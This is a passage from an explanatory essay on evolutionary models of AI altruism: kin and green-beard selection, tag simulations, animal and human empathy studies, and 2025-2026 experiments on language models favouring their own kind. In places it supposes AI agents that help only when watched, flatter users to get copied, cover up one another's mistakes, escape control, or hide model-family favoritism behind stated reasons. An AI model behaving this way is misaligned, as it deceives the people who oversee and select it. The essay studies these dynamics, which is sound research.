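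Hendrycks's argument mainly concerns help for humans. He thinks AI systems might cooperate with one another because each can repay the other, but that people will eventually have too little to offer. He also expects kinship to make AI systems favor their own kind. This part of the argument is weak because he states Hamilton's rule backwards, requiring the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness when it has to be smaller. He also infers relatedness from overall resemblance, noting that humans are closer to cows than to AI systems. AI systems may favor one another for other reasons, but kin selection would need some form of assortment among them, however similar they are.

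Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many gentle and obedient animals because breeders stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. So far, people have decided which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing with other models in the wild.

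Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems to be lethal. A selector's v can therefore be positive or negative, and it can differ between kinds of partner.

They also point out that engineers change their systems deliberately, often in large steps, and borrow ideas from rival designs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a similar difference, with AI systems that design their own descendants instead of mutating at random. Deliberate design makes the replacement arithmetic a poor guide to timing, because a developer can restore coupling in the next version or remove it from every copy in a single update.

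Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. They think current trends could soon make AI systems evolvable.

 

They object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all take part in selection. Later stages of selection can also undo earlier ones, as when a company selects for docility and a platform then selects for whatever holds users' attention. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders with different tastes is still not blind. Thousands of people bred dogs without a common plan, and they produced a wide variety of dogs rather than one selfish type.

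Suppose all selectors copy from one common pool, and a share m of them give the partner's payoff full weight (v = 1) while the rest ignore it. The average weight is then m, and coupling spreads only if mB > C. If B is three times C, selectors who count the partner's payoff must do more than a third of the copying. If each selector instead copies only from its own stock, as dog breeders do, coupled agents can persist in some stocks while selfish ones take over others. Boudry's comparison fits separate stocks better than a common pool.

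A second objection is that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have little effect on the farmers' control over them, while AI developers select for intelligence, which is what gives people control in the first place. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control.

A capable agent might recognize when a selector is watching and help only then. A high v would favor that agent as much as a truly coupled one. Boudry and Friederich answer a similar worry by pointing out that an agent must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But a selfish variant needs to arise only once, through an edit or a side effect of training, and concealment could then protect it.

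Boudry and his critics agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would be dangerous, but disagree about how close such systems are. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to put off affordable measures against it. Boudry expects some systems to escape control eventually, and accepts that incomplete attempts to eliminate them would favor the ones hardest to eliminate.

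Agents that escaped would start with whatever coupling their developers had given them. Nobody would be selecting them for their partners' welfare, so v would be zero. A selfish variant could then spread at the rates in the table unless coupled agents mostly met one another or got more help from their partners than selfish agents did.

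## Why does selection favor coupling only to other coupled agents?

Coupled agents can get more help than selfish ones even when everyone meets at random, provided they are choosy about whom they help. A small model, offered as an illustration and not a published result, shows how reliable that choice has to be. It measures the helper's loss and the recipient's gain in copies.

### Helping everyone and helping selectively

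Suppose that a share p of a large population is coupled and each agent has one chance to help a randomly chosen partner. As before, if coupled agents help everybody, all agents receive equal help, but only the coupled ones lose C by helping. Selfish agents are therefore ahead by C at any value of p.

Now let coupled agents look for some sign of coupling before they help. They help a coupled partner with probability t, and they mistakenly help a selfish one with probability f. The average payoffs are:

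Coupled: ptB − C[pt + (1 − p)f]

Selfish: pfB

Subtracting the second from the first gives p(t − f)(B − C) − Cf. Coupling therefore spreads once its share of the population exceeds

p = Cf / [(t − f)(B − C)]

With B = 3, C = 1 and t = 0.9, the required share depends on the error rate as follows:

| Chance of helping a selfish partner (f) | Share above which coupling spreads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
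| 0.1 | 6.25% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.6 or more | None |

When half the population is coupled and the error rate f is 0.3, coupled agents gain a net 0.75 copies and selfish agents gain 0.45. If only a tenth is coupled, coupled agents lose 0.09 copies and selfish agents gain 0.09. A single coupled agent in a selfish population fails at any error rate above zero, because all its help goes to selfish partners. If a company released enough coupled agents to make up a tenth of the population, they would spread at f = 0.1 but die out at f = 0.3.

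Recognition works by raising relatedness between those who give help and those who receive it. At f = 0.3 and a coupled share of 25 percent, half of the agents that receive help are coupled. The earlier formula for similarity above the population average then gives r = (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or one third. This equals C/B, as r does at every other tipping point between zero and 100 percent. Hamilton's rule still determines the outcome, even though agents are no more likely to meet their own type.

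The model also shows why choosy coupling displaces coupling to everyone. Suppose half the population is selfish, t is 0.9, f is 0.1, and both kinds of coupled agent show the sign. Both kinds then receive equal help, but an agent that helps everyone gives up 1 copy per round, while a choosy one gives up 0.5. Dawkins's kin altruists had the same advantage over universal altruists.

The selection pressure that makes agents choosy also favors helping coupled partners less. An agent that shows the sign but helps coupled partners only half the time gives up less than one that always helps them, and receives just as much. One that never helps gives up nothing. In the model, t stays high only if the sign itself depends on helping.

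### Green-beard traits

Biologists know this problem from green-beard genes, a thought experiment that Hamilton came up with and Dawkins developed and named. *Selfish genetic elements* describes such a gene as one that gives its carriers a visible label (say, a green beard), lets them recognize the label in others, and makes them help whoever has it. The thought experiment shows that selection for the helping behavior depends on relatedness at the gene behind it, even if two carriers are unrelated everywhere else in their genomes.

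Queller (2011), in *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind*, calls this "kind selection" to distinguish it from kin selection. Kin are similar across the whole genome, so many genes can evolve to improve the help they give one another. Carriers of a green-beard gene are reliably similar only at that gene, so Queller expects the traits that evolve through kind selection to be simple. This limit may matter less for software, because copying a whole agent copies its sign, its coupling and everything else together.

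Biologists have found several green-beards, though theorists long did not take the idea seriously. In fission yeast, the gene *gsf2* produces a surface protein that makes cells clump together, protecting them from stress. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* compares strains that are identical except for this gene. Cells with the protein stick preferentially to one another, so the clumping depends on this gene rather than on general kinship. Even so, cells without the protein reduce the fitness of those with it when the two grow together.

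The standard weakness of a green-beard is the "false-beard", an individual that shows the label but gives no help. In the recognition model, suppose a quarter of the selfish agents learn to imitate the sign perfectly. Coupled agents help these imitators 90 percent of the time and other selfish agents 10 percent of the time, so f averages 0.3. The share of agents that must be coupled for coupling to spread rises from 6.25 to 25 percent. It keeps rising because imitators receive nine times as much help as other selfish agents and soon replace them.

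In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, cheats depend on displaying a compatible label. When food runs out, the amoeba's cells gather into a stalk topped by spores, and the cells in the stalk die. According to *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, this altruism depends on a match between the cells' versions of two genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*. Mutants with an inactive *tgrB1* cheat when mixed with other cells, but not if they also lack *tgrC1*, because they then no longer display a compatible label. The cheats probably disappear in nature because they form few spores when they develop among their own kind.

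For artificial agents, a name or a greeting would be a poor sign of coupling, because anyone can copy it into a selfish agent. A record of past help would be harder to fake, although an agent could build up a good record and then stop helping. Reading the partner's coupling strength, w, from its code would bring f close to zero, but only for designs that still store w as a number when they act, as Sanyal's planner does.

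### Simulations with arbitrary tags

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, used 100 simulated agents to test whether a sign that means nothing at the start can sustain help. Each agent had a tolerance and a tag, which was a random number between 0 and 1. It had three chances per generation to donate to a random partner, and did so if their tags differed by no more than its own tolerance. Each donation lowered the donor's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. The program then compared each agent with another at random, and the one with the higher score left an offspring. One offspring in ten received a new random tag, and one in ten received a slightly different tolerance.

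Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents donated at 73.6 percent of their opportunities, a rate they reached by becoming more selective about whom they helped. At the start, tolerance averaged about 0.5 and agents donated about 67 percent of the time. Less tolerant agents received as much and gave less, so they took over. By generation 70 of one run, average tolerance had fallen to 0.02 and the donation rate to 43 percent. Small groups with nearly identical tags then began to prosper by helping one another, until one such group made up 75 to 80 percent of the population.

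No cluster lasted. With few outsiders nearby, selection against tolerance was weak, and average tolerance drifted up from 0.010 when a cluster became dominant to 0.027 near its end. Eventually a mutant appeared with a similar tag and a much lower tolerance. It received help from most of the cluster but gave little back, and its descendants formed the next cluster.

The donation rate was sensitive to the settings. It was only 4.3 percent when agents had two chances to donate per generation instead of three. With three chances, the rate hardly changed as the cost of donating rose from 0.05 to 0.3, but it fell to 24.7 percent at a cost of 0.5 and 2.2 percent at 0.6.

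In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt the model twice, independently, and exposed weaknesses in the original. The results depended heavily on a rule that tolerance could not fall below zero, which meant that two agents with identical tags always helped each other. Offspring usually inherit their parent's tag exactly, and ten generations after a cluster became dominant, 97 percent of its members shared one tag. Most agents therefore could not be selfish toward most of the partners they met. When critics let tolerance fall just below zero, the donation rate dropped to about 1.5 percent.

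The model's designers replied that this change also biased mutation strongly toward agents that never donate. They accepted that cheats can invade any one cluster, but argued that the overall rate depends on how quickly new clusters replace the old ones. Later simulations varied both what a cheat could do and how far away an agent's partners were. The agents stood in a ring, and they also competed to reproduce over the same distance. The table gives donation rates late in the runs, with a mutation rate of 1 percent:

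| What a cheat can do | Partners from the whole population | Partners are the two nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot refuse an identical tag | 97.7% | 91.8% |
| Refuse everyone through a tolerance below zero | 8.4% | 86.6% |
| Switch off helping, though mutation can restore it | 1.5% | 15.7% |
| Switch off helping for good | 0% | 0% |

Cheats that could never switch back usually took over within 10 to 20 generations, too fast for one-way mutation alone to explain. The table suggests that agents are much more likely to resist cheats when they live among their own descendants, and that an arbitrary tag does little to protect them otherwise. A selfish variant made by deleting the coupling from an agent's code belongs in one of the last two rows, depending on whether anyone ever restores it.

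Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, reached a more hopeful result by allowing many beard colors. When agents always inherited color and altruism together, the population was highly unstable and lost its altruism. When separate, loosely linked genes controlled the two traits, many colors coexisted, and altruism persisted even with weak spatial structure. Cheats accumulate in a common color, while altruists with a rare color have few cheats among them and can spread until cheats catch up. For coupled agents, the equivalent would be to change the sign whenever imitators have learned it.

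Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod gave their agents fixed colors and a place to live. In their 2006 model, agents of four colors occupy a grid of 50 by 50 cells and interact with adjacent neighbors. Each agent inherits one rule for partners of its own color and another for partners of other colors. An agent has a 12 percent base chance of reproducing each round. Helping takes 1 percentage point off that chance, and receiving help adds 3. Offspring settle in an empty cell next to their parent. Near the end of 2,000 rounds, the population looked like this:

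| Rule | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Help only one's own color | 75% |
| Help everyone | 15% |
| Help nobody | 8% |
| Help only other colors | 2% |

Halving or doubling the main settings changed these shares very little, so the narrowing is more robust here than in Riolo and colleagues' model. But *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* reports that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups, and that the results depend on its assumptions about geography. Neighbors in the model are often close relatives, which is enough to make helping them worthwhile. The colors then influence who gets help along the borders between groups. The model is therefore decent evidence that selection narrows help once groups exist, but not that help needs groups to survive.

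### Altruism joined to hostility

Agents that help only their own kind might also harm outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, modeled these two tendencies as separate inherited traits in early human foragers. They use "parochialism" to mean hostility to other groups, whereas agents with parochial coupling merely lack concern for outsiders.

The simulated population has 20 groups of 26 people. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 shared by the whole group, and so gets back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Tolerant people gain from peaceful exchange with tolerant people in other groups, and parochial people miss these gains. Within a group, selection therefore works against both altruism and parochialism.

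War can reverse this. Only people with both traits fight. A meeting is more likely to turn hostile the more parochial either group is. The chance that hostility leads to war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, so it is 20 percent if 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other are fighters. A war kills 14 percent of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die in this example, and the winners' offspring replace the dead.

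The population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people are parochial altruists and three quarters of the meetings between groups are hostile. In the peaceful state, 4 percent of people are parochial altruists and 24 percent of the meetings are hostile. Neither altruism nor hostility to other groups lasts without the other, because altruists who don't fight bring their group no victories, and hostile people who aren't altruists start conflicts but won't risk their lives in them. The population can switch from peace to war in under 200 generations.

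Choi and Bowles note that nobody has found genes of this kind, and that teaching and other social influences readily redirect or override human parochialism. The result also depends on small groups and limited migration, which keep groups different enough for one to overwhelm another.

Favoring one's own group does not require hostility to outsiders. An agent that withholds help keeps the fitness it would have lost by helping, whereas attacking an outsider lowers its fitness. If attacks weaken a rival type, every agent that shows the attackers' sign benefits, including those that never attack. Peaceful agents then do better than hostile ones in the same group, as they do in Choi and Bowles's model when war is left out. Agents in Riolo and colleagues' simulation and in Hammond and Axelrod's cannot harm a partner, yet selection still narrows whom they help.

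Hostility can evolve without war if the attackers' own label protects them. Queller describes fire ant workers that identify and attack queens lacking a green-beard gene. Among artificial agents, selection should reduce coupling strength toward outsiders to zero but not below, unless hostility brings some such advantage, for example in a contest where teams can disable one another and the winning team supplies the replacements.

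### Agents that read others through themselves

Help can narrow without any change in inherited weights, either because food is short or because of how an agent learns what its partner needs. Yoshida and Man studied this learning in runs where the Possessor had to judge the Partner's energy from its outward expression.

Yoshida and Man represented an expression as a list of five numbers, which a small neural network, the encoder, computed from the agent's energy. Both agents used the same encoder, with fixed random weights. Yoshida and Man compare this with animals of one species, whose bodies show similar emotions in similar ways. The Possessor trained a second network, the self-decoder, to infer its own energy, which it could check directly, from its own expressions. It then applied the self-decoder to the Partner's expression and used the resulting estimate of the Partner's energy in its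 coupled drive.

To find out how much this training mattered, Yoshida and Man repeated the earlier walking-task runs with a decoder that kept its random starting weights:

| What the Possessor has besides coupling | Steps of joint survival, trained decoder | Steps of joint survival, untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| The Partner's expression | 2625 ± 499 | 1125 ± 802 |
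| The Partner's decoded energy | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

Training the decoder clearly helped in the last two rows and possibly in the first. Without coupling, pairs lasted only about 300 to 370 steps regardless of the decoder. Oddly, coupled pairs with an untrained decoder still lasted at least three times that long. Yoshida and Man saw nothing similar in the simpler food-sharing task and suspect that the continuous energy levels caused this. Perhaps a random decoder still turns different expressions into different numbers, and feeding the Partner sometimes moves those numbers in the right direction by chance.

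Yoshida and Man never tested agents with different encoders, but a simplified case suggests what would happen. Suppose an agent's expression is a single number equal to its energy level, and it meets a partner whose body expresses everything half as strongly. When the partner is at −0.6, it looks to the agent as if it were at −0.3. Food that moves the partner to −0.5 lowers its true drive by 0.11, but the agent sees a drop of only about 0.03, from 0.09 to 0.0625.

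At w = 0.5, the agent now acts as if its coupling strength toward this partner were 0.125. Suppose it holds one piece of food and is itself at −0.2, so that eating would lower its own drive by 0.03. It feeds a partner with a body like its own but not the partner with the unfamiliar body, even though its w is the same toward both. If the unfamiliar body instead expressed everything twice as strongly, the agent would overestimate the partner's hunger and might feed it too often. If the expressions had no consistent relation to the agent's own, help might stop altogether, as it did when Sanyal gave a planner the wrong value for its partner's energy.

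A self-trained decoder therefore favors agents with similar bodies, whether or not they are coupled. It can read a selfish agent of the same make as easily as a coupled one. In the recognition model, t and f would be equal among agents with the same body, and selfish agents would stay ahead. The decoder protects coupling only where body type correlates with coupling, for instance if one manufacturer couples all its robots and its competitors couple none. Body type then works as a tag and, like other tags, is vulnerable to imitation. A selfish agent could also evolve to look hungrier than it is, though not in Yoshida and Man's experiments, where the encoders are fixed.

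### Partners who are not coupled in return

A person may be fond of a robot but neither carries its inherited coupling nor leaves copies of it. Helping a person therefore does not spread the coupling through relatedness, however much the person benefits.

Take a population in which nearly all agents are coupled, with B = 3, C = 1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Suppose that each agent also gets one chance per round to help a person, again at a cost of 1. Three variants would do as follows:

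| Variant | Net copies from dealings with agents | Cost of helping people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled to agents and people | 1.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coupled to agents only | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Selfish | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The variant that drops only its coupling to people does best. Other agents still recognize it as coupled, so it keeps their help without using resources to help anyone who can't increase its number of copies in return. Concern for people could therefore disappear while concern for other machines remained, and an observer who watched only how the agents treated one another would not notice the change.

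A self-trained decoder could leave people out even sooner. An agent that has learned to recognize its own low battery has learned little about recognizing hunger or fear in a person's face. This gap is easier to close, because a designer can train the decoder on people who report how they feel. Language models could also have the opposite bias. Because they learn from human writing, they may well read a person's distress more accurately than an unfamiliar program's error log.

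The table is the main reason to expect coupling among machines to outlast coupling to humans, but it leaves out the important fact that people, so far, decide which agents to copy. If people copy the agents that help them, part of what they gain comes back to those agents. Queller calls this "kith selection", after an old word for friends and neighbors, and it works between partners that have no genes in common. In a lichen, for example, an alga supplies carbon to a fungus, and a healthier fungus may supply more nitrogen to the alga.

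The share of the benefit that comes back is the stake, s, from the earlier discussion of interdependence, and the condition is again sB > C. If helping a person is worth 3 to that person, and people return half of that by making extra copies of the first variant, that variant gains 1.5. Its total rises to 2.3, which beats the variant that ignores people. With these numbers, s has to exceed one third. Developers who select for their users' welfare can keep s above that level. They can also select against coupling among machines, for example if agents start to cover up one another's mistakes.

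Approval and welfare are not the same, though. Queller distinguishes partners whose general success benefits the helper from partners that benefit it through one particular behavior. With the second kind, the partner's own success is incidental, so the helper can gain by manipulating the partner, even in ways that harm the partner. If people copy agents because they approve of them, an agent that flatters its user may be copied as often as one that helps, while giving up less. Such an agent would be the human-facing equivalent of a false-beard. Copying favors real coupling to people only if it depends on how they fare.

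The two kinds of coupling therefore fail under different conditions. Coupling among machines can survive without people's attention, but it needs a sign that selfish agents can't fake, and the tag simulations suggest that such signs are hard to maintain. People can reward help directly, so coupling to them doesn't depend on a sign, and it lasts as long as they can tell help from flattery and still control which agents are copied.

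## Do animals, people and AI systems help selectively?

In the recognition model, the most successful coupled agents help only partners that show a sign of coupling. Selective help alone is weak evidence for that model, because an agent may also favor partners that are familiar or similar to it without checking whether they help anyone. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary a partner's record of helping independently of its familiarity and similarity. Most experiments on rats, people and language models don't do this. They also don't follow selection over generations, so they can show which cue a helper uses but not how that behavior evolved.

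### Which trapped rats does a rat set free?

Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, put a free rat in an arena with another rat shut in a plastic tube whose door opened only from the outside. Each free rat had an hour-long session on each of 12 days. If the rat hadn't opened the door after 40 minutes, the experimenter opened it halfway. A rat counted as an opener if it opened the door on two consecutive days and at least three times in all. All the rats were male. The free rats were from the white Sprague-Dawley strain, and the trapped rats were either white or from the black-and-white Long-Evans strain.

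| Whom the free white rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| A white rat | That cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| A white rat | White strangers | 10 of 12 |
| A black-and-white rat | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| A white rat | Black-and-white strangers | 4 of 16 |
| A black-and-white rat for two weeks, then a white one | Black-and-white strangers | 8 of 12 |
| Black-and-white rats from birth | Black-and-white strangers | 5 of 8 |
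| Black-and-white rats from birth | White strangers | 1 of 8 |

White rats freed white strangers from a tube about as often as they freed cagemates, although they met a new stranger every day. They left most black-and-white strangers trapped. After two weeks in a cage with one black-and-white rat, they were more likely to free other rats of that strain.

The experiment in the last two rows tested whether genes or experience determine which rats a rat will help. The researchers moved newborn white pups into black-and-white litters and kept them away from their own strain. As adults, these rats tended to free black-and-white strangers and ignore white ones. The only rat that freed white strangers was also the only one that had been with another white pup after its eyes opened.

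Experience therefore seems to determine which rats a rat will help, with genes playing at most an indirect part. Wild rats grow up among relatives, so a rat that helps familiar kinds of rat will usually be helping kin. People similarly use years of living together as a cue to who their siblings are. When fostering separated familiarity from kinship, the rats helped according to familiarity.

The fostering result is statistically weak. A chi-square test on the 5 of 8 and 1 of 8 gives P = 0.04, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives 0.12. The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, and those that became openers took about eight days to learn, compared with four or five for the rest. The experiment had no comparison group of pups fostered within their own strain. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger, since 34 of 47 rats became openers for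 a familiar strain and only 5 of 24 for an unfamiliar one.

The fostered rats also provide a rough test of the idea that an agent infers others' states from its own, as Yoshida and Man's self-trained decoder does. A white rat raised among black-and-white rats still has a white rat's body. If it understood others' distress by comparison with its own, it should have understood white strangers at least as well as black-and-white ones. It helped the white strangers less, so similarity to the helper's own body was not enough to produce help.

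Researchers still disagree about whether rats open the door out of empathy or a wish for company, according to *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019). Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think the free rat wants to end the other's distress. In the 2019 study, female rats opened the door more often and sooner when a cagemate was inside the tube than when it was empty, which either motive could explain. A rat also gives up very little by opening the door, so the task doesn't measure how much it would give up for a familiar partner.

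Few other experiments address this question. Of the 80 studies covered by *In search of prosociality in rodents*, four tested differences between strains and three tested the effect of familiarity. In the only one that compared ages, adult rats selectively freed members of their own group but adolescents did not, so this selectivity may develop as rats grow up.

### Fans, teams and strangers

*Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences* (Hein, Silani and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which soccer fans watched a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive pain. The fans could then reduce that person's pain by taking some of it themselves.

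According to the summary in *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, the brain scans showed more activity in the left anterior insula when a fellow fan was in pain than when a rival was. This difference was associated with a greater willingness to share the fellow fan's pain. When a rival was in pain, activity rose in the right ventral striatum, a region linked to pleasure.

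The anterior insula responds both to a person's own pain and to the sight of someone else's, which makes the experiment the nearest human counterpart to a coupled drive. But the link between brain activity and helping is correlational, and the anterior insula is active in many other situations. The experiment also can't separate the possible cues, because a fellow fan is more similar to the participant than a rival is, belongs to a more familiar group, and may seem more likely to help in return.

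Experiments with assigned teams remove most of these differences, and their results are mixed. In *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, researchers assigned people to mixed-race teams and showed them faces receiving painful or harmless touch. Participants rated themselves as more similar to their own team (3.05) than to the other (2.50), but their brain responses to pain differed by race and not significantly by team. The effect seen in soccer fans therefore did not extend to these newly assigned groups. The racial difference could be due to lifelong familiarity with faces of one's own race, racial attitudes or physical similarity.

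Group membership can change how people behave even when the groups are arbitrary. *Jumping on the 'bad'wagon?* (Lelieveld, Harris and van Dillen, 2020) used a ball-tossing game in which one player left another out. Without groups, participants compensated by throwing the ball to the excluded player more often. They were less likely to do so when the excluder belonged to their own group and the victim to the other. Both players' memberships changed at once, so participants could have cared less about the victim or been reluctant to oppose a member of their own group.

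People with strong empathy overall may still feel much more for some people than for others. Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe tested in 2017 whether this gap, which they call parochial empathy, predicts help and harm better than overall empathy does. They studied Americans' attitudes toward Arabs, Hungarians' toward refugees and Greeks' toward Germans. After controlling for general empathic concern, they found that empathy for the other group predicted more help and less harm, while empathy for one's own group predicted less help and more harm. For an artificial agent, raising every weight by the same amount would likewise leave the gap between them unchanged.

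These were again correlations. *Minding the Gap*, an earlier study by the same researchers, tried to change the gap and found that short descriptions of individuals could narrow it by drawing attention away from group membership and toward what the people were thinking. The descriptions seemed to reduce parochialism without raising empathy overall. The study measured what participants reported feeling, not whether they gave costly help. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* likewise argues that empathy does not require bias toward one's own group, and that people can learn to extend their concern to distant strangers.

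### Do language models prefer text written by language models?

In the AI experiment closest to everyday use, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*AI–AI bias*, 2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions. Each model then chose between the human and machine versions of the same item, seeing each pair in both orders. A few people made the same choices without knowing who had written what.

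The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text:

| Items | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models chose machine-written text more often than people did in five of the six comparisons. If they chose it only because it was better, people should have preferred it as strongly. But there were only 13 human judges, six for each kind of item, so the human rates are uncertain. All five models are also now far behind the best available.

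The models didn't necessarily recognize who had written the text, as Yu (2025) objects in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, because none of the texts were labelled with their author. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept that the models may be reacting to a characteristic style and treating it as a sign of a better product, but point out that human sellers would be just as badly off in that case.

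A model that recognized its own kind might prefer its own text to that of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with the data from Laurito and colleagues. He adjusted for the fact that some models write text that all the others like and that some choosers favor machine text in general. After these adjustments, models showed a preference of 1.9 percentage points for their own text, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis had a 97 percent chance of detecting a preference of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question affects its business.

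Whether a model favors its own text seems to depend on the model and the task. In the abstract of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) report that models screening job applicants preferred résumés they had generated themselves to those written by people or other models, with a bias of 68 to 88 percent against human-written ones. Żatuchin also cites a 2026 comparison in which 20 models judged equally good answers; eight favored their own answers and nine disfavored them.

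These preferences aren't homeostatic coupling, because a model that picks a product description gives nothing up, has no drive to lower and receives no information about anyone's need. They can still affect assortment by influencing who deals with whom. If AI buyers choose sellers by their prose, AI systems will trade more with one another and less with people. But that wouldn't raise relatedness for coupling, because a selfish model can write in the same style as a coupled one. A strong preference for one's own model would bring copies together and could raise relatedness, but Żatuchin's result suggests that any such preference was small in these five models.

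### Which AI systems do AI systems help?

Earlier experiments tested preferences between texts, while experiments in 2026 tested acts of help. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put five models into seven work settings. In one, an agent could give up its places in a queue for computing time so that another agent could work. In another, it could comfort or assist a peer struggling with a proof. Across all settings, Claude Opus 4.8 acted considerately 38 percent of the time and the other models 27 to 32 percent. Cassel and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or are in its fellowship program.

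Claude and Gemini treated members of their own model family better than others, while Grok treated its own family worse. To find out what Claude was responding to, the researchers changed the other agent's label separately from the model behind it. In a procurement task, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Claude Opus 4.8 in 51 percent of cases, but to Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15 percent. Only the label had a significant effect, even though the two models behaved differently. Claude's favoritism therefore has the weakness of a green-beard, because a false label works as well as a true one.

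Claude gave the most help, but Gemini received the most across all five helpers, despite ranking in the middle as a helper. This suggests that the models were not looking for helpful partners. The bias was also not evident from Claude's explanations. Claude usually cited efficiency when it shared with an agent labeled as Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it refused others.

Claude helped more when the need was greater and when helping left less of its other work undone. It was much more likely to abandon its own task for a peer that expressed severe distress than for one that expressed mild distress. When it reviewed conversations between agents, it always intervened against hostile language if doing so left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and intervened less often as that number rose. An agent with a helping threshold would show this pattern, but so would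 a model that had learned people's views about when help is appropriate from their writing. Cassel and colleagues do not claim to have found the motive.

Models could also have learned from human writing to take sides. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only their initial training on text favored the in-group and disparaged outsiders, as did some of the models that had been trained further.

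Other experiments assign models to arbitrary groups. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told 12 models that they belonged to Group Blue and then showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Models adopted that answer 13.3 percent of the time when nobody had a label, 16.4 percent when the peers were Blue and 4.2 percent when they were Green. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effect. The experiment tested whom models believe rather than whom they help, but it shows that a label with no history can influence models when they lose nothing by following it.

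Group labels affect LLM agents' giving less when the agents can keep points for themselves. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in societies of eight, divided into two groups with arbitrary names, and had them share points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. The label alone typically produced a gap of about 6 points in favor of the agent's own group when the agent could keep none for itself, and about 2 when it could keep some. In most models, past rounds influenced the division more than the label did when agents could keep points.

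Chen next replaced the real history with scripted ones. In the first three scripts, agents saw groups favor their own members, saw everyone share equally, or saw their own group favor the other. The fourth also had groups favoring their own members, but the particular insider had been stingy toward the agent and the particular outsider generous. The figures for five of the 18 models show points given to the insider minus points given to the outsider:

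| Model | Groups favor their own | Everyone shares equally | Own group favors the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do, but that stronger models stop conforming when an individual's record gives them reason to. Of the 15 OpenAI models, the 11 strongest favored the generous outsider over the stingy insider, and the four smallest favored the insider. GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models in the last rows split points almost evenly when they played real rounds, so they took sides only after seeing others do so. Opus 5.5 favored the other side when its group did and repaid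 a generous outsider, but it hardly favored its own group even after seeing groups favor their own members.

The points had no use outside the game, and wording affected the results. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini, so Chen makes the stronger claims only for nine models. Training against discrimination can also hide favoritism. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B refused to divide rewards between groups in up to 24 percent of trials in some conditions, but showed modest favoritism when it answered.

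### What do selective helpers respond to?

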